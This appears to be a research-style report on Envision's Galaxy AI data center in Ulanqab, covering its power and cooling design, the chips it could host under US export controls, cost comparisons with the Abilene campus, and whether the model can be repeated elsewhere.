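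The US electrical code does not yet fully support 800-volt DC. Full support is a target for the 2029 edition, and until then each site needs its own approval from local officials. Bontigui and colleagues expect American sites to start with power racks, cabinets that convert ordinary AC into 800-volt DC beside the servers. They expect building-wide DC to follow in late 2028 or 2029, and solid-state transformers (SSTs) to spread from 2029. Flex's *800V直流* (2026) describes a power rack that the company developed with Nvidia for Vera Rubin.

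The dense 800-volt racks that Nvidia planned for 2027 use a design called Kyber. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) covers a SemiAnalysis report of a delay to 2028. Nvidia replied that its roadmap had not changed, according to *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (TechNews, 2026). Supply-chain sources quoted in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) said a delay would matter little to the company's chip plans. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, again described the roadmap as on track, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware).

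If SemiAnalysis is right, the delay comes from a large circuit board that connects the parts of the Kyber rack, not from the 800-volt supply. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* quotes the firm as calling the board hard to manufacture. Without Kyber, though, American operators have less reason to hurry to adopt 800-volt power.

Suppliers outside China are at different stages of bringing solid-state transformers (SSTs) to market. Enphase, an American solar-equipment maker, has a 2028 target for volume deliveries, according to pv magazine USA's *Enphase announces distributed solid-state transformer for AI data centers* (2026). Siemens and its partner Reinhausen were still developing their SST in August. The start-up Amperesand aimed to deploy 30 MW in 2026, six times the capacity of Galaxy's hall, although its first units need a conventional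 transformer in front of them. Large American cloud companies were testing SSTs by May.

Galaxy's 5 MW system is a working pilot, while SemiAnalysis expects wide American use in 2029, so Galaxy's lead is smaller than the gap between the dates. Envision also has competition in China. pv magazine's *Sungrow launches 3 MW solid-state transformer* (2026) describes a commercial unit from Sungrow with the same 800-volt output.

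### Cooling without a central chiller plant

Liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers at Galaxy share one water loop. In a typical liquid-cooled server, coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to the building's water. Air-cooled servers blow out warm air, which heats water inside coils. The water then releases the heat outdoors and returns to the hall without passing through a central chiller plant.

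Outside air can cool the water sufficiently if the servers can use warm water. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin systems can be cooled with water at 45°C. Even summer air in Ulanqab is cooler than that, so servers of this kind would need no refrigeration there. Air-cooled servers usually require intake air below about 27°C, so the water in the coils must be cooler still. On a shared loop, this requirement can limit the water temperature for all the other equipment.

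Ulanqab's cold solves this problem for most of the year. In the remaining weeks, the dry air helps, because evaporating some water can cool the rest below the air temperature. The lower limit is the wet-bulb temperature, which falls as the air gets drier. On a 30°C day, it is about 18°C at 30% relative humidity and about 27°C at 80%. A dry site can therefore cool water without chillers on some hot days when a humid site would need them.

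On hot days, operators without a central chiller plant can let the loop run warmer, if the servers tolerate it, or put small refrigeration units near the air-cooled equipment. Both options work with a shared loop.

Water use is a drawback of evaporative cooling in a dry region, because removing 1 MWh of heat takes about 1.5 cubic metres of water. If phase one ran at its full 120 MW and shed all its heat this way, it would evaporate more than 4,000 cubic metres a day. That is an upper limit for hot weather, not an estimate of Galaxy's consumption. In colder months, dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, can remove the heat with almost no water.

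Most American data centers keep chillers to serve their air-cooled equipment and to allow changes to the mix of air- and liquid-cooled servers later. Tan and colleagues think Galaxy retains much of that flexibility because both kinds of server can use the same loop. Envision also needs it less than many landlords do, because all four phases are built-to-suit. Developers who don't know which servers they will house, or who build where summers are hotter, have more reason to pay for chillers.

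## Which chips it can hold, and how much computing they give

If tenants fill Galaxy with Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, 800 MW will power about half a million of them, which will provide roughly 40% of Abilene's computing. Cheap construction offsets much of the resulting difference in cost, and nearly all of it for some kinds of work. Supply is the harder problem, because filling Galaxy would take almost half of the computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

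### What is known about the chips

Envision has not named a chipmaker or chip model, as Xataka points out. It told Xinhua that Galaxy is for users of Chinese chips, but that describes the customers it wants and doesn't prove which chips its actual customers brought.

The "Chinese chips" could come from Huawei or from other companies. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all making more of their own accelerators, according to Epoch AI. But Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, and Epoch AI has estimated how much computing its Ascend chips provide at two other campuses in Inner Mongolia. Those estimates are the best available guide to Galaxy's computing power.

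Epoch AI measures computing in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed at 8-bit precision divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. An Ascend 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100, and an Nvidia Blackwell chip at Abilene equals about 2.5.

### What Chinese companies can get from Nvidia

The US government lets Nvidia sell its H200 and H20 chips to vetted Chinese companies but bars the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms for the H200, which date from January 2026: officials review each application, shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory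 in the United States must test the chips.

Beijing has been stricter than Washington. In July it was preparing to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). The first deliveries followed in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

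By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. ChinaTalk puts the power draw of an eight-chip H200 server and its network at 10,580 watts, or about 1,320 watts per chip. At that rate, one company's 10,000 chips would use 13 MW, a ninth of the capacity of Galaxy's first phase. The Hong Kong stockpile would need about 790 MW, almost exactly the capacity of the whole campus.

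The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the stockpile is equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, or two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Beijing is leaving these chips in warehouses to avoid relying on American technology.

Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November. The company had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

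Renting Nvidia chips abroad has also become harder. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data center that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The rule may also cover the H200s that Beijing wanted Chinese companies to keep abroad.

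These restrictions make computing inside China more valuable, which helps a landlord like Envision find tenants but doesn't supply those tenants with chips. Some companies are buying weaker Nvidia products instead. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. On the unofficial market, sellers were asking more than $900,000 for an eight-chip H200 server by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

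Galaxy's tenants could therefore have some halls full of Nvidia chips. Unless Beijing releases the Hong Kong stockpile, they will probably need Chinese chips for most of the 800 MW.

### The claim of one million accelerators

A million accelerators on 800 MW would have 800 watts each, including their share of the servers and the network. Huawei's current chips need about twice that. The company's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks and draws nearly 600 kW, by ChinaTalk's figures:

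599,821 W ÷ 384 ≈ 1,560 W per chip

At that rate, 800 MW can power about 512,000 chips. A million chips would need 1.56 GW of IT capacity, or about 1.7 GW with cooling and losses. That fits only within the 2 or 3 GW totals that Envision gave with the million-chip figure.

China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) instead attributes the million chips to the single building of 120,000 square metres. CloudMatrix systems average 24 chips per rack, so a million chips would take nearly 42,000 racks. Each rack would have 2.9 square metres, including aisles, corridors and equipment rooms, which would be very tight. With 512,000 chips, each rack would have a more comfortable 5.6 square metres.

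A million chips could still fit on 800 MW if the tenants used smaller accelerators, or if Envision were counting the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, since each 910C contains two. But nothing Envision has published suggests that it counts this way, and the larger campus is a simpler explanation.

### The claim of one million petaflops

Envision also says Galaxy will provide one million petaflops (PFLOPS), without stating the precision. Divided among a million accelerators, that is 1 PFLOPS each. Epoch AI gives the same speed for Huawei's new Ascend 950 at 8-bit precision. The match could be a coincidence, since both numbers are round, but 8-bit precision is the most natural reading of Envision's figure.

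On that reading, the finished campus would have about 505,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene already has about twice as much computing as that, 2 million PFLOPS at 8 bits, on 824 MW. If Envision meant 16-bit precision, Galaxy would roughly equal Abilene. The Ascend 950 runs twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so if Envision meant 4-bit precision, Galaxy would have a quarter of Abilene's computing.

Global Times repeats another claim by Envision, that Galaxy has the highest token output of any AI data center. Tokens are the word fragments that AI models read and write. How fast a chip produces them often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data, than on how fast it calculates. A million Ascend 950DTs, the better-equipped version of the Ascend 950, would have about 4 million terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth, compared with about 3.3 million for Abilene's roughly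 400,000 Nvidia chips. Envision's claim cannot be true of a campus with 120 MW finished, but on paper it could be true of the full plan if no larger American site existed by the time it was built.

### Computing per megawatt

The table illustrates how much computing different chips would provide at Galaxy if tenants filled every rack. It uses Epoch AI's data on computing per megawatt at comparable sites.

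| Chips | H100-equivalents per MW | First 120 MW | All 800 MW | Share of Abilene's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Ascend 910C, as at Horinger | 476 | 57,000 | 381,000 | 37% |
| Ascend 910C, as at VNET | 557 | 67,000 | 445,000 | 44% |
| Ascend 950DT, as planned at Horinger | 274 | 33,000 | 219,000 | 22% |
| Nvidia H200 | 655 | 79,000 | 524,000 | 51% |
| Nvidia B200 and B300, as at Abilene | 1,237 | 148,000 | 989,000 | 97% |

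The H200 row uses ChinaTalk's power figures and sets aside the same share of power for storage and ordinary processors as its example site.

Nobody measured these rates at the sites. Cottier and Bye estimated that the four buildings with dense cooling at Horinger have a combined IT capacity of 286 MW, based on how much heat the visible cooling equipment can remove. They judged that three of the four were running, partly because spinning fans cause coloured ghosting in satellite images.

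Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus it covers has roughly 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, assuming that chips go into use about four months after Huawei sells them. Together these equal 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. It also scales down its figure for the campus because only about 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied. If Galaxy were equally full, 800 MW of 910Cs would provide 290,000–340,000 H100-equivalents.

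Even that would make Galaxy one of China's largest AI sites, with about four times the computing power Horinger has now. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger today.

The Ascend 950DT is newer than the 910C but provides much less 8-bit computing per megawatt. According to Epoch AI, Huawei gave the 950 smaller pieces of silicon, probably because Chinese factories can make them with fewer defects. But the 950DT has about a quarter more memory bandwidth than the 910C and can calculate at 4 bits. Its rate is the least certain in the table because it comes from a building that Huawei is still constructing and that Epoch AI doesn't expect to open until 2028.

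Goldman Sachs estimated in July that Chinese chips provide 10–30% as much computing per watt as imported ones, according to 世界新聞網. Epoch AI's figures are higher, putting the 910C at 38–45% of the Blackwell chips at Abilene. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) is consistent with Epoch AI's figures. It reports that Huawei's system needs 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same 16-bit computing, which is 40% as much computing per watt. Goldman's range may include weaker Chinese chips or allow for how the chips perform in use.

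Huawei's Ascend chips seem to perform worse in use than their specifications suggest. Goldman also estimated that servers with 910B or 910C chips produce a sixth to a third as many tokens a day as those with Nvidia's H800, an H100 modified for the Chinese market. Going by its specifications, the 910C should come much closer. Software is a likely cause. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The 40% in the table is therefore better read as an upper limit for 910Cs than as a forecast.

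### When a cheap building makes up for weaker chips

Because Epoch AI uses one cost per MW for every site, its Ascend sites automatically come out at 2.2 to 2.6 times Abilene's cost per H100-equivalent. A fair comparison needs separate prices for buildings and servers:

Cost per H100-equivalent = (building cost per MW + server cost per MW) ÷ H100-equivalents per MW

ChinaTalk prices a CloudMatrix 384 at about $8 million, or $13.3 million per MW. It prices Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that draws 145 kW, at $2.6 million, or $17.9 million per MW. The table combines these prices with the construction costs discussed earlier. The last column gives the cost per unit of memory bandwidth.

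| Servers and building | Building cost per MW | Cost per H100-equivalent | Cost per TB/s of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, American building | $12 million | $24,100 | $7,500 |
| Nvidia, dearer American building | $15 million | $26,500 | $8,300 |
| Huawei, at an American building price | $12 million | $52,100 | $12,400 |
| Huawei, at Galaxy's building price | $3 million | $33,600 | $8,000 |
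| Huawei, in a free building | $0 | $27,400 | $6,500 |

Paying Galaxy's price instead of $12 million per MW cuts the cost of Huawei computing by more than a third and removes about two-thirds of the gap with Nvidia.

For work limited by calculating speed, which includes much of AI training, Galaxy would still cost 27–39% more per H100-equivalent. At these server prices, even a free building would not close the gap. To close it, Huawei would have to cut the price of a CloudMatrix from $8 million to between $5.2 million and $5.9 million.

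For work limited by memory bandwidth, Galaxy's cheap building almost completely offsets its weaker chips. Such work costs 6% more at Galaxy than at an American site built for $12 million per MW, and 4% less than at one built for $15 million per MW. Inference, which means running finished models for users, is often limited by memory bandwidth. This fits Beijing's policy, since CNA reports that officials want companies to use Chinese chips for inference and save their H200s for training.

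The results depend heavily on what Nvidia's servers cost. Epoch AI assumes $26 million per MW for servers and networks at American sites. That figure would raise the American cost to $30,600–33,000 per H100-equivalent, only slightly below Galaxy's. But a large Huawei site would also need network equipment that the CloudMatrix price excludes, so the true gap is probably wider.

American sites are also moving to Nvidia's Rubin chips. Goldman Sachs assumes each Rubin chip costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3,000 watts, which comes to about $26.8 million per MW. Nvidia claims 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. Even if the real gain were only twofold, computing in a building that cost $15 million per MW would cost about $16,800 per H100-equivalent, half of what it costs at Galaxy.

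Goldman estimates that Chinese chips have two to four times the capital cost of imported chips for the same computing, according to 世界新聞網. That estimate is worse than any of these calculations. ChinaTalk's prices give a ratio of 1.9 for the servers alone, just below Goldman's range. If Chinese chips also gave only a tenth as much computing per watt as Blackwell, which is Goldman's lowest estimate of efficiency, Galaxy's building alone would cost about $24,000 per H100-equivalent, as much as the American building and servers together.

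Prices on the unofficial market also suggest that these comparisons make Huawei's chips look better than they are. The October asking price for H200 servers works out at more than $112,000 per H100-equivalent, four times the price of a CloudMatrix on the same basis. Sellers could hardly ask so much if buyers could easily get Ascend chips and do the same work with them.

Inner Mongolia's cheap electricity doesn't fully offset the higher power use of Huawei's CloudMatrix. At the region's price of 5.5 cents per kWh, electricity for a CloudMatrix costs about $990 a year per H100-equivalent, compared with about $640 for Nvidia's rack at 9 cents, which ChinaTalk gives as the American industrial average.

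### Using more chips, and where they run out

The main counterargument is that China can use more chips. Patel and colleagues argued in April 2025 that it makes sense for Huawei to give up power efficiency because China is short of silicon, not power. Each Huawei 910C is about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but Huawei's CloudMatrix system has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack. The system is almost twice as fast as the rack and draws about four times the power.

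The same approach could work for whole campuses. Matching Abilene's computing with 910Cs would take 1.8–2.1 GW of IT capacity. At Galaxy's price, the halls would cost $5.5–6.4 billion, less than the roughly $9.9 billion Abilene's construction would cost at Epoch AI's standard rate. Envision's plans for Inner Mongolia are large enough to include that much.

It would also take 1.3 million chips, which is most of the 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Those 1.5 million chips would provide about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Abilene alone has more than that, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year.

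The shortage is mainly of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Chinese factories have only begun to make it in quantity, and export controls have cut off legal supplies from abroad since December 2024. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 shows how Huawei is coping:

- **950PR:** 750,000 chips with slower memory in place of HBM, designed for the part of inference that needs less bandwidth.
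- **910C:** 430,000 chips using stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM.
- **950DT:** 320,000 chips, three-quarters of them with Chinese HBM and the rest with smuggled HBM.

Galaxy's first phase would need 75,000–88,000 910Cs. That equals 5–6% of Huawei's chip production this year, a quantity a large internet company could plausibly obtain. The full campus would need 500,000–585,000, more than the 2026 production of that model. Once the foreign memory runs out, the later phases would have to use 950s or other companies' chips. By Epoch AI's figures for Horinger, 800 MW would power about 450,000 950DTs, again more than this year's production.

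Chip supply should improve, but perhaps not soon enough for Galaxy. Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026) reports a forecast for the silicon wafers used in advanced processors. Growth at that rate would double supply in less than two years. But more processors won't help without enough memory to go with them. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis was more optimistic than Epoch AI about how many chips Huawei could make, but also expected memory to become the bottleneck.

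Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei could produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Under very optimistic assumptions about growth in memory production, this would rise to 12–18 million in 2030. Envision wants to finish all 800 MW of the campus by the end of 2027, when its tenants would be competing with other new data centers in China for Huawei's Ascend chips.

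## Whether the approach can be repeated

Chinese developers already repeat most of what makes Galaxy quick and cheap, both in Ulanqab and elsewhere in China. Projects abroad could in principle get more than half of the construction savings by using Chinese equipment and designs, but they would not have China's labor, state-funded grid or easy permitting. Envision wants 5 GW of desert campuses worldwide by 2030.

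### The boom around Galaxy

The Chahar zone has 22 projects and nearly 30,000 construction workers, according to Liu Junping, an official on the zone's administrative committee quoted by Global Times. Galaxy is not the largest planned project in the area. The AI developers DeepSeek and Z.AI are building data centers of a gigawatt or more there, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), a Bloomberg article based partly on BloombergNEF research.

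The totals for the city and the region include both finished and planned halls. In the table, the first Ulanqab figures come from Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), which cites Goldman Sachs. The 15 GW figure comes from an unnamed executive at a large company in the area, whom Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu interviewed for a Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic. The Inner Mongolia figure comes from Tan and colleagues, and the national figures come from Everlyn and colleagues.

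| Stage | Place | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Operating in 2025 | Ulanqab | about 1.2 GW |
| Under construction, autumn 2026 | Chahar zone | 22 projects, total not published |
| Operating and planned, June 2026 | Ulanqab | about 12.5 GW |
| Committed, October 2026 | Ulanqab | about 15 GW |
| Announced | Inner Mongolia | 25 GW |
| Delivered | China | over 24 GW |
| Planned with delivery dates | China | about 20 GW |
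| Announced only | China | about 30 GW |
| Capacity at the end of 2026 | United States | 56 GW |

The two large figures for Ulanqab may both be right, since companies kept signing contracts between June and October and "committed" can mean different things. Either way, only about a tenth of the capacity existed in 2025. The gap between planned and existing capacity is wider for some developers. Epoch AI estimates that VNET's campus in the city runs 221 MW and describes it as part of a 10 GW project.

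Announcements of new data centers are weak evidence that they will be built, because some developers profit from the announcement itself. Tan and colleagues report that industrial groups from energy, construction and electrical equipment are moving into data centers despite thin returns. Envision hopes to sell more of its own equipment, but many listed companies are drawn by the prospect of a higher share price, which can come long before a data center is built.

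Other developers in the region match Galaxy's construction cost and speed, and its cooling design is common there. Some also build a power supply along with the halls, as Envision does. Centrin Data, also known as Zhongjin, has 300 MW of wind and solar plants and 45 MW of storage connected to its Ulanqab site by a 16 km line, according to Global Times' *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes*. Chindata Group announced a gigawatt-scale campus in the city in *Chindata and HEC Deepen Collaboration with AI Compute Projects* (2025), with its own green power line and a site next to a factory that makes foil for capacitors. Galaxy differs in having an owner that makes wind turbines and batteries, and in its small 800-volt hall.

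The low cost doesn't depend on Ulanqab either. Világgazdaság reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that building there costs about 20% less than in China's big cities. If a megawatt costs $3 million in Ulanqab, it would cost about $3.75 million in a big city, still a quarter of the American price implied by SemiAnalysis's figures.

### How demand moved inland

Chinese authorities approved the eight hubs of Eastern Data, Western Compute, along with ten data center clusters, in February 2022 (People's Daily Online, *China's east-to-west computing resource transfer project in full swing*, 2022). Hub status brings investment and better network access, but also targets for occupancy, efficiency and clean power. According to China Daily, Ulanqab's main data center parks are in the Horinger cluster, so the cluster's 80% green power requirement probably applies to Galaxy.

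Companies started moving inland before the programme existed. China Telecom began work on a data center near Hohhot, Inner Mongolia's capital, in 2011, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. Huawei was discussing a site in Ulanqab by 2013, and Apple signed an agreement there in 2018. Alibaba Cloud opened its first Ulanqab project in 2020, but Caixin Global reports that demand took off only in late 2023. That was more than a year after the programme's launch and around the time Chinese companies were rushing to train large AI models. The policy prepared the region for data centers, but the demand seems to have come from AI.

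The shift inland is clearest in planned projects. BloombergNEF finds that more than half of China's data center pipeline is now in the north and northwest, and expects the area to have up to a third of the country's live capacity by 2030. TMTPost's *中国AI热潮，正把数据中心“搬”向草原* (2026) puts over 80% of China's AI computing in the eight hubs, but three of those surround Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so the figure is weak evidence of a move inland.

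The programme assigns work that can't wait, such as autonomous driving, to eastern sites, and storage and model training to western ones. Ulanqab doesn't fit this division neatly because it is so close to Beijing. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so the 700 km round trip takes at least 3.5 milliseconds. The actual delay is about four milliseconds, which a chatbot user wouldn't notice. Even to Guangzhou, about 2,000 km away, the minimum round trip is only 20 milliseconds.

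Alibaba Cloud's Wang Chaoyang told Caixin Global that inference was moving east, toward users, while training moved west. If that continues, it will hurt Galaxy, because Chinese chips in a cheap building come closest to Nvidia's on cost when they run inference. The network delay to Beijing gives tenants little reason to move inference east, though.

### Whether the halls are empty

Alibaba's chief executive has said that almost no chips in the company's cloud servers are idle. Huxiu compares this with an estimate by the server maker Inspur that China's AI data centers use only about 30% of their computing capacity on average.

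Part of the contradiction arises because "use" has several meanings. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), a commentary also on Huxiu, lists five measures: how many racks hold equipment, how much of that equipment is switched on, how heavily the chips are loaded, how much of their training time is productive, and whether anyone pays for the result. One center in western China had equipment in fewer than half its racks and used less than 30% of what was installed, so less than 15% of its potential capacity was in use. A writer could accurately quote any of these three figures. The commentary also criticises a widely repeated JPMorgan figure, that up to 80% of China's data centers may be idle, because it combines ordinary data centers with AI ones.

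Rack occupancy is the easiest measure to compare. In the Chahar zone, 460,000 racks are operating, or 64% of those built, compared with 71.4% nationally at the end of June 2026, according to industry ministry data in ITHome's *IDC：2030 年，全球数据中心机柜量将达 5800 万架*. A lower rate is normal where developers have just finished many halls, so the gap doesn't prove a lack of demand.

Sources give three competing explanations for the empty space. Everlyn and colleagues say the Chinese industry developed by renting small spaces to many customers, which left too many such sites and too little AI capacity. Goldman Sachs says new halls are filling slowly because chips are scarce. Critics blame local governments. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* argues that Eastern Data, Western Compute made these governments compete with one another, which led to speculative building. Asia Financial's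 *Subsidies And Homegrown Tech* describes "blind investment" in remote provinces that lack the customers or skills to use it. Huxiu suggests that officials overbuild because they are judged on investment, racks and petaflops, whereas companies care about what an hour of computing costs.

Occupancy figures by building age, size and lease status would mostly settle why racks are empty. If SemiAnalysis is right, the empty racks are mostly in older buildings for small customers. If chips are the problem, the empty racks are in new halls whose tenants have signed leases and are waiting for servers. If local governments overbuilt, many new halls have no tenant. Huxiu mentions a new hall in a western park, built for 100,000 Chinese chips, with equipment in less than 20% of its racks. This suggests that old sites aren't the only ones standing empty, but without knowing whether anyone had leased the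 hall, it's impossible to tell whether the cause is a lack of chips or overbuilding.

SemiAnalysis tracks leases and deliveries for each building, and Tan and colleagues say the data contradict reports of empty halls in Inner Mongolia. But SemiAnalysis sells the data, so outsiders can't easily check this claim.

Electricity use is a rough public test of whether data halls are operating, since an empty hall needs very little power. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kWh in 2025, an average of about 490 MW, and averaged about 920 MW in the first half of 2026. Operators are evidently switching on many machines there, which supports SemiAnalysis's view of the city, though not necessarily its view of the whole country. The test can't show how much useful work the machines do.

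Edison Lee, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Olcott and Wu that demand was growing too fast for overbuilding to be a risk, and asked instead whether the data centers could get enough chips. Galaxy's halls have committed tenants, so they are much more likely to sit empty because of slow chip deliveries than because of a lack of customers.

### What the region may run short of

Inner Mongolia has plenty of power for now. David Fishman, an energy analyst at the Lantau Group, told Olcott and Wu that the region may have the largest local electricity surplus in the world. Western Inner Mongolia also has its own grid, Mengxi, separate from the one that serves most of China.

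Nearby surplus clean power won't be enough to run all the data centers developers have promised. A local official told Global Times that the area around the planned zero-carbon park in the Chahar zone has room for about 10 GW of wind and solar plants, which could generate more than 30 billion kWh a year and meet future growth in demand. That is an average of 3.4 GW. Running 15 GW of data centers at full load would take 131 billion kWh a year, over four times as much, so most of the power would have to come from farther away or from coal. The Star reports that in some parts of China, grid connections already take longer to build than data centers.

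Water is a more local problem. Ulanqab has a history of drought, and in May 2026 about 491,000 hectares of its farmland were dry to some degree, according to CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026). Regional rules forbid data centers from cooling their equipment with groundwater, so many use treated wastewater. Data centers used 1.54 million cubic metres of water in 2025, 0.33% of the city's total.

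That is about 0.36 litres per kWh. At the same rate, 15 GW running year-round would need about 47 million cubic metres, a tenth of the city's current use. Ulanqab produces about 72 million cubic metres of treated wastewater a year, of which about 30 million are still available, according to UA.News' *Ulanqab in China signs 109 computing center projects*. The spare supply would support roughly 9.6 GW. That is enough for Galaxy's 800 MW, but a lack of water could stop the city from building everything on its list unless more operators choose dry cooling. UCloud, a cloud company with a campus there, says its air-cooled chillers use 92% less water than conventional systems, though chillers need more electricity.

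Land is cheap for developers. One farmer told CNA that he received more than 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for 0.7 hectares. At that rate, compensation for the 73 hectares of VNET's planned cluster would come to about $3 million, the cost of building one megawatt of capacity. Developers also pay the government for land rights, so this isn't the full price.

Some residents have had to move. One, a restaurant owner, lost his old location when workers demolished a highway, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, which retells a CNN visit. He now has twice as many customers, though he finds the area dirtier. Journalists have reported no organised opposition, but this doesn't show that residents consent, because the government rarely tolerates protest of any kind, according to CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center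 boom*.

The city itself has earned little so far. Its computing industry paid 368 million yuan (about $55 million) in tax in 2025, and a data center creates roughly 15 jobs per hectare. Guizhou, a southern province that courted data centers earlier, now has one of China's heaviest debt burdens, and its wage growth over the past decade was the second lowest in the country, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Data centers are surely not the only cause, but local governments elsewhere might hesitate to court them the same way.

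### What other countries could copy

Equipment is the easiest part of the approach to repeat elsewhere, and it has the largest effect on cost. If it makes up about 70% of construction costs in both countries, an American developer who paid the same equipment prices as the Chinese landlord GDS would cut the total from $15 million per MW to $6.6 million. That would achieve 70% of the whole saving without Chinese construction workers.

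This is a best case because it ignores shipping, tariffs and American safety certification, and assumes that the American developer would accept the simpler Chinese designs. Some of GDS's equipment cost may also really be cheap installation labor. Still, such a building with Nvidia's servers would provide computing for about $19,800 per H100-equivalent, a quarter less than in a $15 million building and far below Galaxy's $33,600 with Huawei chips. Cheap Chinese construction would produce the cheapest computing outside China, because tenants there can buy better chips.

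Prefabrication can also be used elsewhere, because it moves work from the site to a factory. Wang of Alibaba Cloud has argued that China should export modular data centers for this reason. SemiAnalysis describes American sites that already use the method, where concrete walls arrive as finished panels and electrical rooms arrive wired. Prefabrication is most valuable where workers are scarce.

A developer can also build power plants alongside the data halls almost anywhere that has wind, sun or gas, as Crusoe did at Abilene. But Galaxy's wind farms work because a strong grid backs them up, and that grid is a public investment that a private company can't bring to a new site. Everlyn and colleagues report that China's grid companies will spend over $746 billion between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years.

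Faster construction is also of little use to a developer who can't get permission to build. In Virginia, the developer QTS cancelled its planned Digital Gateway campus. *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure* (Hsiao, 2026) cites the cancellation as evidence that land, power and local support may now matter as much as chips. The Next Web reports that opposition stalled about $130 billion of American projects in three months. Galaxy would be easier to repeat in countries with many migrant workers and governments that allot land quickly than in the United States.

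### Envision's plan for 5 GW

In August 2026, Envision repeated its 5 GW target for Mission Gobi, its desert data center plan, in comments to Global Times, but named no site besides Galaxy. If its 3 GW of plans in Inner Mongolia count toward that target, only 2 GW would be left for everywhere else.

To reach 5 GW by the end of 2030, Envision would have to add nearly 100 MW a month from November 2026, about twice the average pace needed to finish Galaxy on time. It could do that by building several campuses at once, if it finds tenants for them.

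The approach would be harder to repeat in a hot desert. Galaxy can do without a central chiller plant because the Gobi is cold for much of the year. In a hot desert, outside air would be too warm to cool air-cooled servers for much of the summer, and evaporative cooling would need water that such places lack. Envision would have to add refrigeration or accept only servers that can be cooled with very warm water.

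Chinese internet companies, the customers Envision knows best, are also expanding in places with a different climate. Everlyn and colleagues expect these companies to be leasing nearly 4 GW of capacity abroad by 2029. Much of the Chinese investment that Huxiu describes is in Southeast Asia, including about a third of the $49 billion committed to data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor. Johor is humid and has little wind, so Envision could sell batteries and transformers there, but not much else of what it built in Ulanqab.
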